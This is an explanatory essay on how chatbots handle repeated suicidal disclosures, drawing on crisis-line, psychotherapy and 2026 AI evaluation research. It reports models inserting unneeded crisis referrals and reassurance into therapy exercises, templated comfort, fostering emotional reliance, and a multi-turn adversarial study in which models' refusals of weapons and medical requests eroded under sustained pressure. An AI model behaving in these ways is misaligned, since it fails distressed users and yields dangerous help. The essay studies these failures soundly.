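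*The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, an online retelling of Aesop's fable, has the boy warn of a 5% chance of a wolf. The villagers take each night without a wolf as proof that he was wrong, and eventually a wolf eats them. Even if the boy's estimate were exactly right every time, nine warnings in a row would pass without a wolf 63% of the time.

When I invented the two halves, I also assumed that each person's danger stays the same from night to night and that the replies made no difference. Either assumption could be wrong. A person who was stable for nine weeks can lose a job in the tenth, and some people may have got through earlier nights partly because somebody took their message seriously.

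Calling the nine messages false alarms is also a mistake, because what the person wrote about how they felt can be true even if no attempt follows. In *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing note on disaster warnings, Mackie (2023) makes the related point that a quiet night doesn't refute a properly worded warning, any more than a house that doesn't burn down refutes fire insurance.

People do lose faith in alarms, however, which the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz called the false alarm effect. His *Cry Wolf* (1984) describes a series of experiments that began with simple threats, then added the chance to take protective action, and found the effect to be fairly strong and reliable. A more recent experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn found that more false alarms moderately reduced people's trust in weather warnings and their willingness to follow them (Insurance Journal, *How ‘Crying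 Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance*, 2015).

Outside the laboratory the effect is less consistent. About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern states for *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019) and found that the actual share of false alarms in a county did not predict whether its residents took protective action. This may be because residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. In other experiments, participants ignored many alarms from an unreliable system, but far fewer once they could check whether an alarm was genuine. A chatbot can also check by asking the person whether they are safe.

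Even a helper who has correctly learned that most signals are false alarms should usually respond to the next one, because failing to ask someone in acute danger does far more harm than asking someone who is safe. If it does a thousand times as much harm on average, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of danger is above about one in a thousand. Every row of the Bayes table gives a probability well above that.

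More drastic steps need a higher probability of danger. If sending the police to someone who is safe does a tenth of the harm of failing to send them to someone in danger, the threshold for sending them is a probability of about 9%. Three independent signals would pass that threshold, but three restatements of the same signal would not. How much repetition adds to the probability therefore matters a great deal for any step the person may experience as an emergency, but hardly at all for asking about safety.

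### People who call crisis lines often

Crisis lines have dealt with repeated distress calls for decades. *How to Help Frequent Callers to Suicide Prevention Helplines* (Mishara, 2024) reports that 185 people made about 7% of the calls to the US national suicide prevention line in October 2020. Staff can come to see such callers as raising false alarms. *Systematic Review of Research and Interventions With Frequent Callers* (Mishara, Côté and Dargis) notes that some in the field believe repeat callers are bored, lonely or manipulative and not actually suicidal.

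The largest study to test that belief, *Frequent callers to crisis helplines* by Spittal, Fedyszyn and colleagues, analysed 411,725 calls to Lifeline, Australia's biggest crisis line, over eighteen months in 2011 to 2013. The calls came from 98,174 phone numbers, each treated as one person. The study defined frequent callers as people who rang at a rate of about twenty calls a month for at least a week. They were 2.6% of callers and made 60.1% of the calls. Staff had identified suicide as a safety issue for 75.4% of them, compared with 22.0% of all callers. After adjustment for factors such as age and sex, callers with this safety issue had 4.6 times the odds of being frequent callers compared with those without it.

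This finding supports rising concern less strongly than it appears to, because of how the researchers counted. They recorded a person as suicidal if staff had flagged a suicide risk in any of their calls, and frequent callers made 95 calls each on average. If every call had just a 1.5% chance of a flag, 95 calls would produce at least one flag about 76% of the time. Adjusting for age and sex doesn't remove this problem. The study shows that most frequent callers had been at risk at some point, which refutes the idea that they are merely lonely, but it cannot show that a frequent caller's next call is more dangerous than another caller's.

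Other findings, on suicidal thinking among frequent users, conflict. *Tracking and Profiling Repeated Users Over Time in Text-Based Counseling* notes that many studies found more of it in this group, while one systematic review found no difference, and attributes the conflict to inconsistent definitions of "frequent". Pirkis, Middleton and colleagues (2016), in *Frequent callers to telephone helplines*, asked 69 frequent callers to Lifeline what had prompted the call they had just made. Callers could give several reasons. The most common, given by 86%, was that they regularly rang to let Lifeline know how they were feeling, but 39% said they were in an immediate crisis.

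A counsellor who assumed that a regular caller was only checking in would therefore be wrong about two times in five, at least by the callers' own account. The sample was small and came from two centres. But the case for reduced concern depends on frequent callers being in less danger than others, and none of these studies found that. Researchers disagree about whether frequent callers are in more danger or about the same.

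Current professional advice favors the more cautious approach. LifeLine International's *Frequent Caller Management* (2026), a guide for crisis services worldwide, says that frequent callers are more likely than others to be suicidal and that staff must check their safety. It warns that punitive limits on access could be harmful. Some services do limit calls, but those who recommend limits still want staff to keep assessing suicide risk.

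### The cost of too much concern

Some people live for years with suicidal thoughts that don't get much stronger or weaker. One of them might tell a chatbot about these thoughts most evenings, much as Lifeline's regular callers ring to say how they are feeling. An assistant whose concern rose with each message would be far more alarmed in March than in January, even though nothing in the person's life had changed.

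That alarm could do harm. The assistant might interrupt every conversation with safety questions, or refuse to discuss anything else. Morrin and colleagues warn that people may stop using a system they find intrusive or rigid, and they compare a chatbot that abruptly refuses to continue with a psychotherapist who walks out when the conversation becomes difficult. Their evidence comes from psychotherapy, where endings that come too early or that the therapist imposes tend to go with worse outcomes, and from crisis lines, where a dropped call can interrupt someone who was calming down. Nobody has shown the same for chatbots, but a person who gets an alarmed reply every time may stop mentioning the thoughts, and Morrin and colleagues observe that the patients at highest risk are sometimes those who say the least.

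According to *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (Gould and colleagues, 2016), staff on the American national crisis line may take the most drastic step, sending emergency services without a caller's consent, only if nothing less invasive would keep the caller alive. The number of earlier calls does not meet that test.

Stable suicidal thoughts still carry risk. In the analysis by Ribeiro and colleagues, people with a history of suicidal thoughts had about twice the odds of later dying by suicide, so the assistant should still ask this person about safety. It can take account of what they have already explained when it asks, and become more alarmed if something changes. If they have ended every such message for two months by saying they would never act on the thoughts, and one evening they leave that out, the assistant has a reason for more concern that it could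 not have had on the first night.

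## The case for changing the response instead of repeating it

Someone who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts most evenings will have read about sixty replies after two months. If every reply offers sympathy, a breathing exercise and the number of a crisis line, the sixtieth contains little the person hasn't already tried or turned down. The case for changing the response is that the assistant should have tried something else by then.

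Some therapists argue that the same comfort can do harm if a person gets it often enough. Three established treatments rely partly on that idea, and in each, the therapist deliberately withholds something most people would consider kind.

### Reassurance in obsessive-compulsive disorder

People with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) have unwanted thoughts that frighten them, and they try to relieve the fear with repeated acts, or compulsions. Asking for reassurance can be a compulsion. Suppose a woman fears she has left the gas stove on and asks her husband whether it is off. He says it is, her fear drops at once, and the relief makes her more likely to ask next time. She never finds out that the fear would have faded without his answer. His answer also can't make her certain, because she can always wonder whether he looked properly.

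Repetition may itself increase the doubt. In 2003, Marcel van den Hout and Merel Kindt had healthy volunteers repeatedly check a virtual gas stove. The volunteers remembered the last check as accurately as a comparison group did, but their memories were less vivid and they trusted them less.

The standard psychological treatment for OCD is exposure and response prevention, in which the person faces the feared situation without carrying out the compulsion. Relatives often agree to stop answering requests for reassurance. In a 2005 trial of 122 adults by Edna Foa and colleagues, 62% of those who had this therapy responded, compared with 42% on the drug clomipramine and 8% on a placebo. The trial did not isolate the effect of limiting reassurance. Eli Lebowitz and colleagues came closer to doing so in 2020, when they treated anxious children by training only the parents to give less reassurance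 and express more support. The children did about as well as others who had therapy themselves, although the trial covered childhood anxiety in general, not OCD.

Clinicians disagree most about how to withhold reassurance. A flat refusal can leave the person frightened and alone, so Paul Salkovskis and others recommend giving support instead of reassurance. The husband might say he can see how scared she is and stay with her until the fear passes, without discussing the stove.

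Some people with OCD have intrusive thoughts of killing themselves, which horrify them, and repeatedly ask whether they might do it. A chatbot that assures them each time that they never would is taking part in the compulsion, and it may also be wrong. A 2017 Swedish study of national health records found that people with OCD were about ten times as likely as others to die by suicide.

Reassuring someone means claiming that their fear is unfounded, and an assistant doesn't have to make that claim to provide any of the six parts of care. It can express concern and ask about safety without promising that nothing will happen. The distinction is less clear in practice, because a person with this kind of OCD may hear every safety question as a sign that the assistant has doubts too.

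### Distress in prolonged exposure therapy

Foa also developed prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder. The patient closes their eyes and recounts the traumatic memory aloud in the present tense, often several times in a session. The therapist occasionally asks them to rate their distress and encourages them to continue, but does not try to calm them. Patients with this disorder tend to avoid their memories, and the treatment is supposed to teach them that they can bear the distress without anyone soothing it. They lose the chance to learn this if the therapist soothes them.

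The treatment works for many people. In 2010, Mark Powers and colleagues pooled 13 trials with 675 patients and estimated that the average patient in prolonged exposure ended up better off than 86% of those in control groups. But it did not outperform other active treatments, and many people find it hard to finish. In a 2022 trial with 916 American veterans, more than half of those who started prolonged exposure dropped out.

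Researchers also disagree about why exposure works. The original theory was that fear has to fall while the patient faces the memory. Michelle Craske and colleagues argue that how much fear falls within a session is a poor guide to who recovers, and that patients instead learn a new expectation that competes with the old one. How much a little comfort interferes is also unclear. In 2016, Ann Meulders and colleagues pooled experiments on whether people should give up the small things that make them feel safe during exposure, and found no clear advantage either way. A therapist's occasional kind word may therefore do less damage than a strict reading of the method implies.

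### Contact after self-harm in dialectical behaviour therapy

Marsha Linehan developed dialectical behaviour therapy for people who are suicidal over long periods, many of whom have borderline personality disorder. Clients see a therapist every week and may phone between sessions for help getting through a crisis. After an act of self-harm, though, they lose phone contact for 24 hours, unless their life is in danger. Scheduled sessions still go ahead, and at the next one the client and therapist work through what led to the self-harm.

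Linehan reasoned that if a therapist's longest and warmest conversations come just after self-harm, the client may unintentionally learn to depend on self-harm to get them. Under the rule, a client gets help if they phone before self-harming but has to wait if they phone afterwards.

In a 2006 trial of 101 women by Linehan and colleagues, 23% of those in dialectical behaviour therapy attempted suicide over two years, compared with 46% of those treated by other expert therapists. In 2009, Shelley McMain and colleagues compared the therapy with well-organised general psychiatric care in 180 patients and found no such advantage. Both trials tested the whole treatment, including skills classes and a support team for the therapists, so they provide no evidence about the 24-hour rule by itself.

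The reasoning behind the rule also fits some people better than others. In 2018, Peter Taylor and colleagues pooled studies of why people injure themselves without meaning to die. Between 66% and 81% gave reasons to do with their own feelings, such as relief from distress, and between 33% and 56% gave reasons involving other people, such as showing how bad they felt. Many of them were not injuring themselves to get a response from others, so withholding a phone call would not remove their reason for doing it.

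Of the three practices, this one conflicts most directly with constant care, because the therapist withholds contact. But a chatbot that follows constant care already serves much of the rule's purpose, because if it is as attentive the day before self-harm as the day after, the user gains no attention by self-harming. Linehan's argument is a stronger objection to rising concern, because an assistant that grew warmer with each worse disclosure could teach a lonely user to disclose something worse. The assistant could avoid this by responding to mounting signals with closer questions about safety rather than more affection.

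### Crisis lines in the middle of a therapy exercise

Therapists who hold back comfort need to recognise when comfort is out of place. Language models often fail at this, according to *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, an April 2026 paper by computer scientists and clinical psychologists (BN, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave four models 250 moments from synthetic prolonged exposure sessions, covering 20 kinds of trauma, and had each model write what the therapist should say next. Three larger models then scored every reply on six criteria, including whether it acknowledged the patient's distress, mentioned crisis services only when there was a clinical reason to, and resembled what a therapist following the method would have written.

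In one scene, a patient is reliving a car crash and describes shaking and being unable to move. The example reply supplied for comparison asks only for a distress rating. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite instead told the patient to notice their feet on the floor, assured them they were safe, and suggested emergency services or a crisis line if they could not keep themselves safe. In 49 flagged cases, the same model treated a memory as an emergency that was still happening. It advised a patient recalling a hostage-taking to follow the instructions of the authorities on the scene.

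The judges flagged 274 cases in which a model brought up crisis lines or emergency services in an exercise where they did not belong. The models differed greatly, as the table shows. Its last column comes from a second test, in which the models helped clients question an unhelpful thought and find a more balanced one. BN and colleagues added a line to 29 of those exercises so that the client also mentioned something like thoughts of hurting themselves.

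| Model | Flagged crisis referrals during exposure | Exposure replies containing "you are safe" | Exercises with added distress in which a judge flagged a safety insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 139 | 41.6% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 83 | 36.8% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50 | 1.6% | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 34.4% | 31% |

The figure of 274 seems to be a count of judges' verdicts, so a reply that all three judges flagged would be counted three times. The judges agreed moderately on whether a mention of crisis services was appropriate (a kappa of 0.51, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), but no better than chance on false reassurance. One judge gave the replies an average of 0.90 for therapeutic appropriateness and another gave them 0.52, apparently because the stricter judge took the therapy into account and the other marked the replies as ordinary supportive conversation.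 No clinician checked any of the verdicts.

BN and colleagues blame safety training, which teaches models to calm people and direct them to help. That is plausible, but they did not compare any model before and after such training. The two models with the most flagged referrals in the exposure scenes had none in the second test, whose instructions barred all four models from mentioning crisis resources unless the client was in imminent danger. Telling a model what kind of conversation it is in may solve much of the problem, but the second test also used a different type of exercise.

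Sonnet's 31% is harder to count as a failure. Sonnet typically acknowledged the client's remark about thoughts of self-harm, completed the exercise and then asked whether the client was safe. BN and colleagues argue that a client would take this to mean the therapist cares more about liability than about the work. But a therapist would need a good reason to pass over the remark, such as having discussed it with the client the week before.

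None of these scenarios tested repetition, but they are still relevant. A crisis referral that suits one situation can be wrong in another, and when a chatbot answers a tenth message, the nine earlier ones are part of the situation.

### What a template does on its tenth use

Models also tend to give comfort in the same form every time. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, collected replies to people who wrote about their troubles on Reddit. They sorted the replies' contents into ten tactics, such as validating a feeling, paraphrasing what the person wrote, giving advice and asking a question. In their first study, readers rated the empathy of replies from three models between 4.14 and 4.20 out of 5, compared with 3.71 for replies from people with psychology degrees.

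Most of the models' replies followed one template. They could open with an expression of feeling, such as being sorry to hear the news. They then alternated between paraphrase and validation, sometimes with encouragement, before giving advice and information tied to the person's situation. They could then return to validation and give more advice. In the first study, 83% to 90% of the models' replies fit this template, compared with 40% of the human ones. In a second study, with newer models and ordinary Reddit users, 60% to 83% of the models' replies fit it, compared with 6% of the human ones.

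In the first study, few replies contained a question, from about 1% to 11% depending on the model. Two of the six parts of care, asking about safety and inviting the person to go on, usually take the form of a question, so a reply can match the template and please its readers while leaving both out. The instructions may have contributed, since they called for a single reply of 100 to 150 words and gave the person no chance to answer. The models are also several generations old, and replies from newer ones may contain more questions.

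Gueorguieva and colleagues think the pattern goes unnoticed at first and becomes noticeable after several interactions. They did not test this, since every reader saw replies to different people's troubles. Some tactics will probably lose their effect sooner than others. A paraphrase shows a person that the assistant has taken in what they wrote, but if the paraphrase on the tenth evening covers only the latest message, it shows them that the previous nine evenings made no difference. Advice to talk to someone they trust is useless if they have already explained why they can't. Validation might stay effective longer, because people do not seem to tire of hearing "that sounds awful" from a friend if they believe the friend means it.

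Changing the vocabulary would not help much, because the template is a sequence of steps that a model can repeat in new words. Some sameness is also useful. A crisis line's number should be identical every time, and a person in acute danger may cope better with a short, familiar instruction than with a new one. The reply most needs to change where it should depend on what has happened since the last message.

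### Emotional reliance

People who get used to the comfort may also withdraw from their friends, as Inzlicht and colleagues warned. NPR reported that Sophie Rottenberg told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but did not tell her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Nobody can know whether she would have told one of them without the chatbot, but each reply that met her need for the evening left her with a little less reason to do so.

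OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the same share as for explicit signs of suicidal planning. The company distinguishes healthy use from exclusive attachment that interferes with a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. Researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran a four-week trial with nearly a thousand people, and those who used ChatGPT most ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. But participants chose how much to use it, so it is hard to tell whether heavy use made people lonelier or lonely people used it more.

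Both OpenAI and Anthropic have written down how their assistants should handle reliance. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave, and the October revision made explicit that they should support and respect a user's relationships with other people. In a later explanation of the document, OpenAI commits to optimising replies for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, an essay from inside the company, says ChatGPT's default personality should be warm without seeking an emotional bond.

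OpenAI has also published a sample reply to a user who prefers talking to AI over people. In it, ChatGPT thanks the user, says it is meant to add to what people give, not replace it, and asks what makes these conversations feel easier. That question suits a repeated disclosure well, because the answer might reveal why the person keeps turning to the AI instead of the crisis line or the sister.

Anthropic says it did not design its assistant, Claude, for emotional support, but people use it that way, and the company wants it to respond with empathy and be honest about its limitations as an AI. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, is the document Anthropic uses to shape Claude's behaviour. It counts reliance as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person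 having other good sources of support.

By that test, a man who writes to Claude each evening because it helps him sleep may be relying on it acceptably. But if he has stopped returning his sister's calls since he began, he might be less happy with that reliance on reflection. The assistant can tell which description fits better only by asking about his life outside the conversation.

Askell and Carlsmith also give a reason to avoid mechanical referrals. They fear that if Anthropic trained Claude always to recommend professional help on emotional topics, even when that did not serve the person, Claude might generalise from the rule and come to care more about covering itself than about the person. This counts against adding the same crisis line to every reply for two months without ever asking why the person hasn't called. But their example concerns emotional topics in general, so it doesn't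 justify leaving out a crisis line when somebody has a plan to kill themselves.

Discouraging reliance has costs of its own. When OpenAI prepared to retire its GPT-4o model in February 2026, some of the people still using it complained that the newer GPT-5.2 was not on the same wavelength, partly because of its guardrails against the kind of relationship they had formed, as Fortune (2026) reported. Someone in distress who hears on the tenth evening that they ought to talk to other people may conclude that the chatbot has had enough of them too. (Some chatbots have the opposite fault and present themselves as the support the user needs.)

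### What a general chatbot lacks

A therapist who withholds comfort does so as part of a treatment plan. Before prolonged exposure begins, the therapist explains why they won't soothe the patient, and the patient agrees. The therapist then watches the patient throughout, helps them make sense of the memory afterwards, and sees them again the following week. Linehan's clients learn about the 24-hour rule at the start, and the rule makes sense only because they can phone before they harm themselves. Families of people with OCD usually agree with them in advance on what to say when they ask for reassurance.

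A general chatbot usually has no diagnosis to go on, so it cannot tell whether a repeated question about suicide is a compulsion, a plea for help or both. The user usually hasn't agreed to go without comfort, either. If the chatbot withholds comfort and the person gets worse, it cannot phone them the next day, and they may not write again. The chatbot may therefore never learn of a mistake that a therapist could correct at the next session.

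This is a strong objection to copying what therapists withhold, and it is decisive against a chatbot that refuses contact after self-harm. It is weaker when the user describes a plan already agreed with a therapist. Suppose a man writes that he has OCD, and that he and his therapist have agreed that nobody should answer when he asks whether he is dangerous. The chatbot can't verify this, but it risks little by going along with it, because it would withhold only an assurance it had no basis for giving. It should not accept a similar claim as a reason to stop asking about suicide, because a mistake there would do far more harm. Companies that build a chatbot for use within therapy can put the plan in the system prompt and arrange for a clinician to follow up.

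The objection also doesn't affect most of the case for changing the response. An assistant doesn't need a treatment plan to remember that a person has already turned down the crisis line, or to ask what happened when they tried the breathing exercise. In both examples the assistant would be adding something, whereas consent and follow-up matter when a helper takes something away from a person.

### The same concern in different words

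Constant care and a changed response conflict less than they seem to. An assistant can keep the same level of concern while changing almost everything else in its reply, including its wording and the help it suggests.

Jerome Motto and Alan Bostrom tested something close to this combination. They followed 843 people who had been in hospital for depression or suicidal thoughts or behaviour and had then declined further treatment. Over five years, staff sent half of them short letters that expressed concern and asked for nothing. They worded each letter differently and answered anything the person had written back. Significantly fewer people in the group that got letters died by suicide over the first two years. Later trials of similar messages have had mixed results. Motto and Bostrom also did not compare varied letters with identical ones, so the benefit may have come from the contact alone.

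In the forty-first turn, the assistant might begin by recalling that the student with the job application wrote something similar near the start. It would ask again whether she is safe tonight, and then whether she thought about calling the crisis line and what put her off. If she says she hates talking on the phone, the assistant can suggest a service that takes text messages. The changed response still includes all the care the situation calls for, and its referral is better than the first because it accounts for why the first one failed.

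The two positions could still lead to different responses when the assistant runs out of new suggestions. By the thirtieth evening, it may have suggested every service available where the person lives, and the person may have explained what is wrong with each. Someone who cared only about variety might stop suggesting them at that point. But the assistant should keep offering them, because the person's circumstances may have changed since they last said no, and they might now call a helpline that was no use to them two months earlier.

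## Whether models still recognise distress late in a conversation

All three positions depend on whether models still recognise distress after a long conversation. An assistant has to recognise the student's distress signal in the forty-first turn before it can ask about her safety, become more worried about her, or suggest a text line instead of a phone line.

*Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation* (Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test so far. It compared 49 language models with eight clinicians. The researchers preregistered the study, meaning they recorded their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis after seeing the results.

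### The same statements at different depths

The researchers took 400 statements that clinicians had validated, some expressing suicidal thoughts and some not, and inserted them into eight transcripts at depths of 0 to 200 turns. Five transcripts were from psychotherapy and three were synthetic. The models and the clinicians had the same yes-or-no task of judging whether a statement expressed suicidal thoughts. The models gave about 1.4 million answers.

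An inserted statement has the same wording at every depth, so if a model recognises the distress in it at depth 0 but misses it at depth 200, the text before it is the likely cause. That text could legitimately change what the statement means, but then the clinicians should also have done worse at depth 200, and they did not.

Kalinich and colleagues scored the answers with a common measure of detection called F1. It combines precision, the share of flagged statements that really are suicidal, with recall, the share of suicidal statements that the model flags:

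F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose 50 out of 100 statements express suicidal thoughts. A model flags 40 statements and is right about 36 of them. Its precision is 36/40, or 0.90, its recall is 36/50, or 0.72, and its F1 is 0.80. A perfect detector would have an F1 of 1. But 0.80 is less impressive than it looks, because a useless detector that flagged all 100 statements would still score 0.67.

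F1 also gives equal weight to missed people and false alarms. A second model that flags 70 statements and is right about 48 of them also scores 0.80, but it misses only two suicidal statements, while the first model misses 14. The second model is much better, since missing a person usually matters far more than asking a needless safety question. Equal weighting also means that a fall in F1 could come from a model missing more people or raising more false alarms.

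Every family of models had a lower F1 score for recognising distress later in a conversation. Larger and newer models scored higher, but they declined too. The clinicians' average F1 was 0.86 at both 0 and 200 turns.

The researchers then tested twelve of the best models in conversations of up to 1,500 turns, varying the kind of conversation that came before the statement. The content of the conversation, not length alone, explained the changes in F1. F1 fell most after adversarial text, which works against a model's safeguards. Two conversations with the same number of turns can therefore affect a model quite differently, so describing a risk as appearing "after 200 turns" is incomplete.

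Restating the instructions restored much of the lost performance. After therapy transcripts, F1 rose by a median of 0.12, recovering 89% of the loss. After adversarial text, it rose by a median of 0.08, recovering only 38%. Dividing the medians suggests original losses of roughly 0.13 and 0.21. At least after the therapy transcripts, the models could still recognise suicidal thoughts but did so less reliably until the instructions were restated.

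### A declining model can still beat a steady human

At 200 turns, eight of the nine proprietary models still scored higher than the clinicians' average, even though the models had got worse as the conversation went on and the clinicians had not.

A model can get worse during a conversation and still outperform a clinician, as an example with invented numbers shows. Of the same 100 statements, 50 are suicidal. A clinician who catches 43 of these and wrongly flags seven others scores 0.86 at any point in the conversation. A model that initially catches 48, with one false alarm, scores 0.97. By turn 200 it catches 45, with five false alarms, and scores 0.90. It then misses five suicidal statements, up from two but still fewer than the clinician's seven.

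The right comparison depends on the decision. A hospital choosing between a model and a clinician to screen long transcripts should compare their scores at the transcript length it will use, and on these results it might well choose the model. But someone already talking to a chatbot usually has no clinician reading along, so the relevant comparison is with the same model at its best. By that standard, the three extra misses are avoidable. Whether care stays constant depends on this second comparison, so outscoring the clinicians doesn't excuse the model's decline.

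The comparison with clinicians is also more limited than it seems. It included only eight clinicians, and the strongest models outscored most of them, but not all. The clinicians judged written statements, whereas in a consulting room they can hear a patient's voice and ask what a remark meant.

The models' instructions told them to look for suicidal thoughts. In ordinary use, a chatbot helping someone improve a job application has no such instruction, or has one in a system prompt many turns back. The study therefore shows how well models can recognise distress when asked to, and they probably do worse when not asked.

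### Steadier results in shorter conversations

One system showed no decline, although the conversations were much shorter. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026) tested a detector that runs beside a chatbot and reads each new message along with all earlier ones. When it flags a message, a second model checks whether the risk is real. The researchers generated the conversations with a simulated user, and five psychologists read them and marked where they saw risk.

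The detector's F1 for any risk of harm was 0.89 in conversations of up to ten turns, 0.90 at 11 to 18 turns and 0.89 at 19 or more. Only 47 of the 400 conversations were in the longest group, too few for a firm conclusion. Most of the researchers work for Sword Health, the company behind the detector.

These scores may also hide a decline because they cover whole conversations. The detector counts as correct if it flags the risk at any point, and a longer conversation gives it more chances. It did less well on individual messages, catching 57% of those the psychologists had marked as risky. In about a fifth of the unsafe conversations, it raised its first alarm two or more turns after they did. Some of that gap reflects how hard it is to identify when risk appears, since the psychologists often disagreed with one another about it.

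Still, a separate detector makes sense given what Kalinich and colleagues found, because a program that only looks for risk doesn't also have to help with a job application.

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) looked at full replies instead of yes-or-no answers. Clinicians wrote 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, and a checklist for each of what a good reply should include. On average, the 25 models tested met 74.2% of the weighted checklist when the person sent a single message, and 68.5% when the conversation had several.

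Rein and colleagues do not claim that this apparent decline means the models got worse from turn to turn. Nearly all the longer conversations had just three user messages, and they were different conversations from the short ones, so they may have been harder or had more demanding checklists. The researchers had tried to measure turn-by-turn change directly by asking clinicians to label every turn, but they dropped the measure because the clinicians agreed barely more than chance (a kappa of about 0.03). When clinicians used the checklist to grade the last reply in the same conversations, their agreement reached a kappa of 0.64.

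Good evidence about late turns is scarce partly because experts apparently can't agree well on the turn at which a conversation went wrong, though they agree fairly well on whether a finished reply contains a particular thing. Kalinich and colleagues avoided this problem by using statements for which they already had the correct answers.

*DistressBench* also shows that a model can recognise a crisis without responding fully to it. When a model met every checklist item for recognising the crisis, it still missed at least one item about outside help 35.3% of the time. In a sample of 200 such conversations, 94.5% included some route to human help. But in about a fifth of the sample's longer conversations, the model had offered a route earlier and left it out of the last reply. Rein and colleagues graded only the last reply, so the earlier offer earned no credit. Someone who thinks an assistant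 shouldn't keep repeating the same help might judge some of those replies less harshly.

### A user who keeps asking

Adversarial text did the most damage in the study by Kalinich and colleagues. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) tested how sustained pressure affects a different part of care, withholding dangerous help. Three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, each conversed with a simulated user. The user was a second copy of the same model, instructed to pursue one harmful aim throughout. A separate program, Llama Guard 4, labelled each reply safe or unsafe.

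The experiment used two harmful requests rather than expressions of distress. One was for specialised medical advice that should come from a professional, and the other was for dangerous information about weapons.

In the short conversations, the researchers generated two possible messages at every step and followed every branch to depth 11, which produced 2,048 paths per tree. Because the number of branches doubles at each step, this quickly becomes impractical, so for longer conversations they followed single paths to depth 101, with 2,500 paths for each combination of model and request. Depth includes messages from both sides, so the assistant had replied about 51 times by then. The table gives the share of replies that Llama Guard labelled safe.

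| Model | Request | First reply | Depth 11 | Depth 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

All three models declined more by depth 11, which is only the assistant's sixth reply, than they did over the next ninety messages. They would have seemed nearly safe in a test that stopped after one reply, but the problem appeared without an especially long conversation.

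Salmani and Lewis had Llama Guard score the user's messages separately from the assistant's, to check whether the replies got worse because the user got better at asking. The user's messages generally became safer over time. After depths of about 30 to 40, around half or more of them counted as safe for much of the remaining conversation, while the assistant's replies continued to get worse. If the assistant had been reacting only to the latest message, milder messages should have brought safer replies.

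This is good evidence that the earlier conversation matters, but it isn't conclusive. Salmani and Lewis acknowledge that a request for more detail on the second step looks harmless by itself but can still be for something dangerous. The results also depend on one automatic judge, which might classify a partial refusal differently from a human reader.

We shouldn't apply these percentages to people in distress, because the models are fairly small and the user was instructed to wear them down, which most people who write about suicide are not trying to do. The experiment is closest to a case like Sophie Rottenberg's third request for a suicide note. We can learn much less from it about what happens when someone repeats that they want to die and asks for nothing.

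### Signals that are subtle or spread out

A statement that clinicians have validated as suicidal is easier to recognise than a remark about cancelling a weekend with a sister. In May 2026 Mpathic, a Seattle company, published a test of six leading models on 300 role plays about suicide that 50 licensed clinicians had designed. The models generally handled explicit risk better than subtle signs, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues*. GeekWire reported that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, did well on obvious signals but less well on subtle early ones.

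Danielle Schlosser, a psychologist who co-founded Mpathic, told Axios that the quality of advice also tends to degrade in extended conversations. This is an informed opinion, as she gave no figure and the company's role plays were only 10 to 15 turns long. Mpathic's press release, *New AI Benchmarking Reveals Leading AI Chatbots––Including Claude, ChatGPT, and Gemini* (2026), reports worse failures over several turns for misinformation, which was tested separately, but not for suicide. Mpathic discloses that it earns money by helping AI companies improve their models, including some of those it tests. Its finding about subtle signs is plausible and fits other research.

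When signs of distress are subtle, it is also easy to mistake a harder test for a worse model. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a simulated lonely retiree comes to depend on a chatbot over ten turns. GPT-4o's score for detecting a crisis fell from 10 out of 10 at the first turn to 4 at the eighth, but it scored 10 at the first turn because there was no crisis to detect yet. It is more useful to compare GPT-4o with GPT-5-mini, which still scored 9.87 over the same turns. Both models are now old, but their difference fits Kalinich and colleagues' finding that newer models do better.

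A more recent experiment kept the person's messages the same and changed only how the chatbot received them. In *Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote eight series of five messages in which a person moves from general distress to acute danger of suicide, and four in which the person is very distressed but not suicidal. They gave each series to ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese chatbot Doubao in three ways. The chatbot received either only the latest message, all the messages so far in one prompt with an instruction to consider everything in them, or the messages one at a time in a natural conversation, replying to each.

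| Outcome | Latest message alone | All messages in one prompt | Natural conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised a risk of suicide | 65% | 85% | 71% |
| Asked directly about safety | 48% | 73% | 56% |
| Recommended suitable outside help in time | 42% | 88% | 50% |
| Saw a risk of suicide where there was none | 12% | 22% | 18% |

The chatbots recognised the risk much more often when all the messages were in one prompt, so earlier signals can improve recognition, which is necessary if concern is to rise as signals repeat. In a natural conversation, the chatbots had the same messages but improved only about a quarter as much. They also raised more false alarms in both formats that included the earlier messages, though each percentage comes from only 60 replies.

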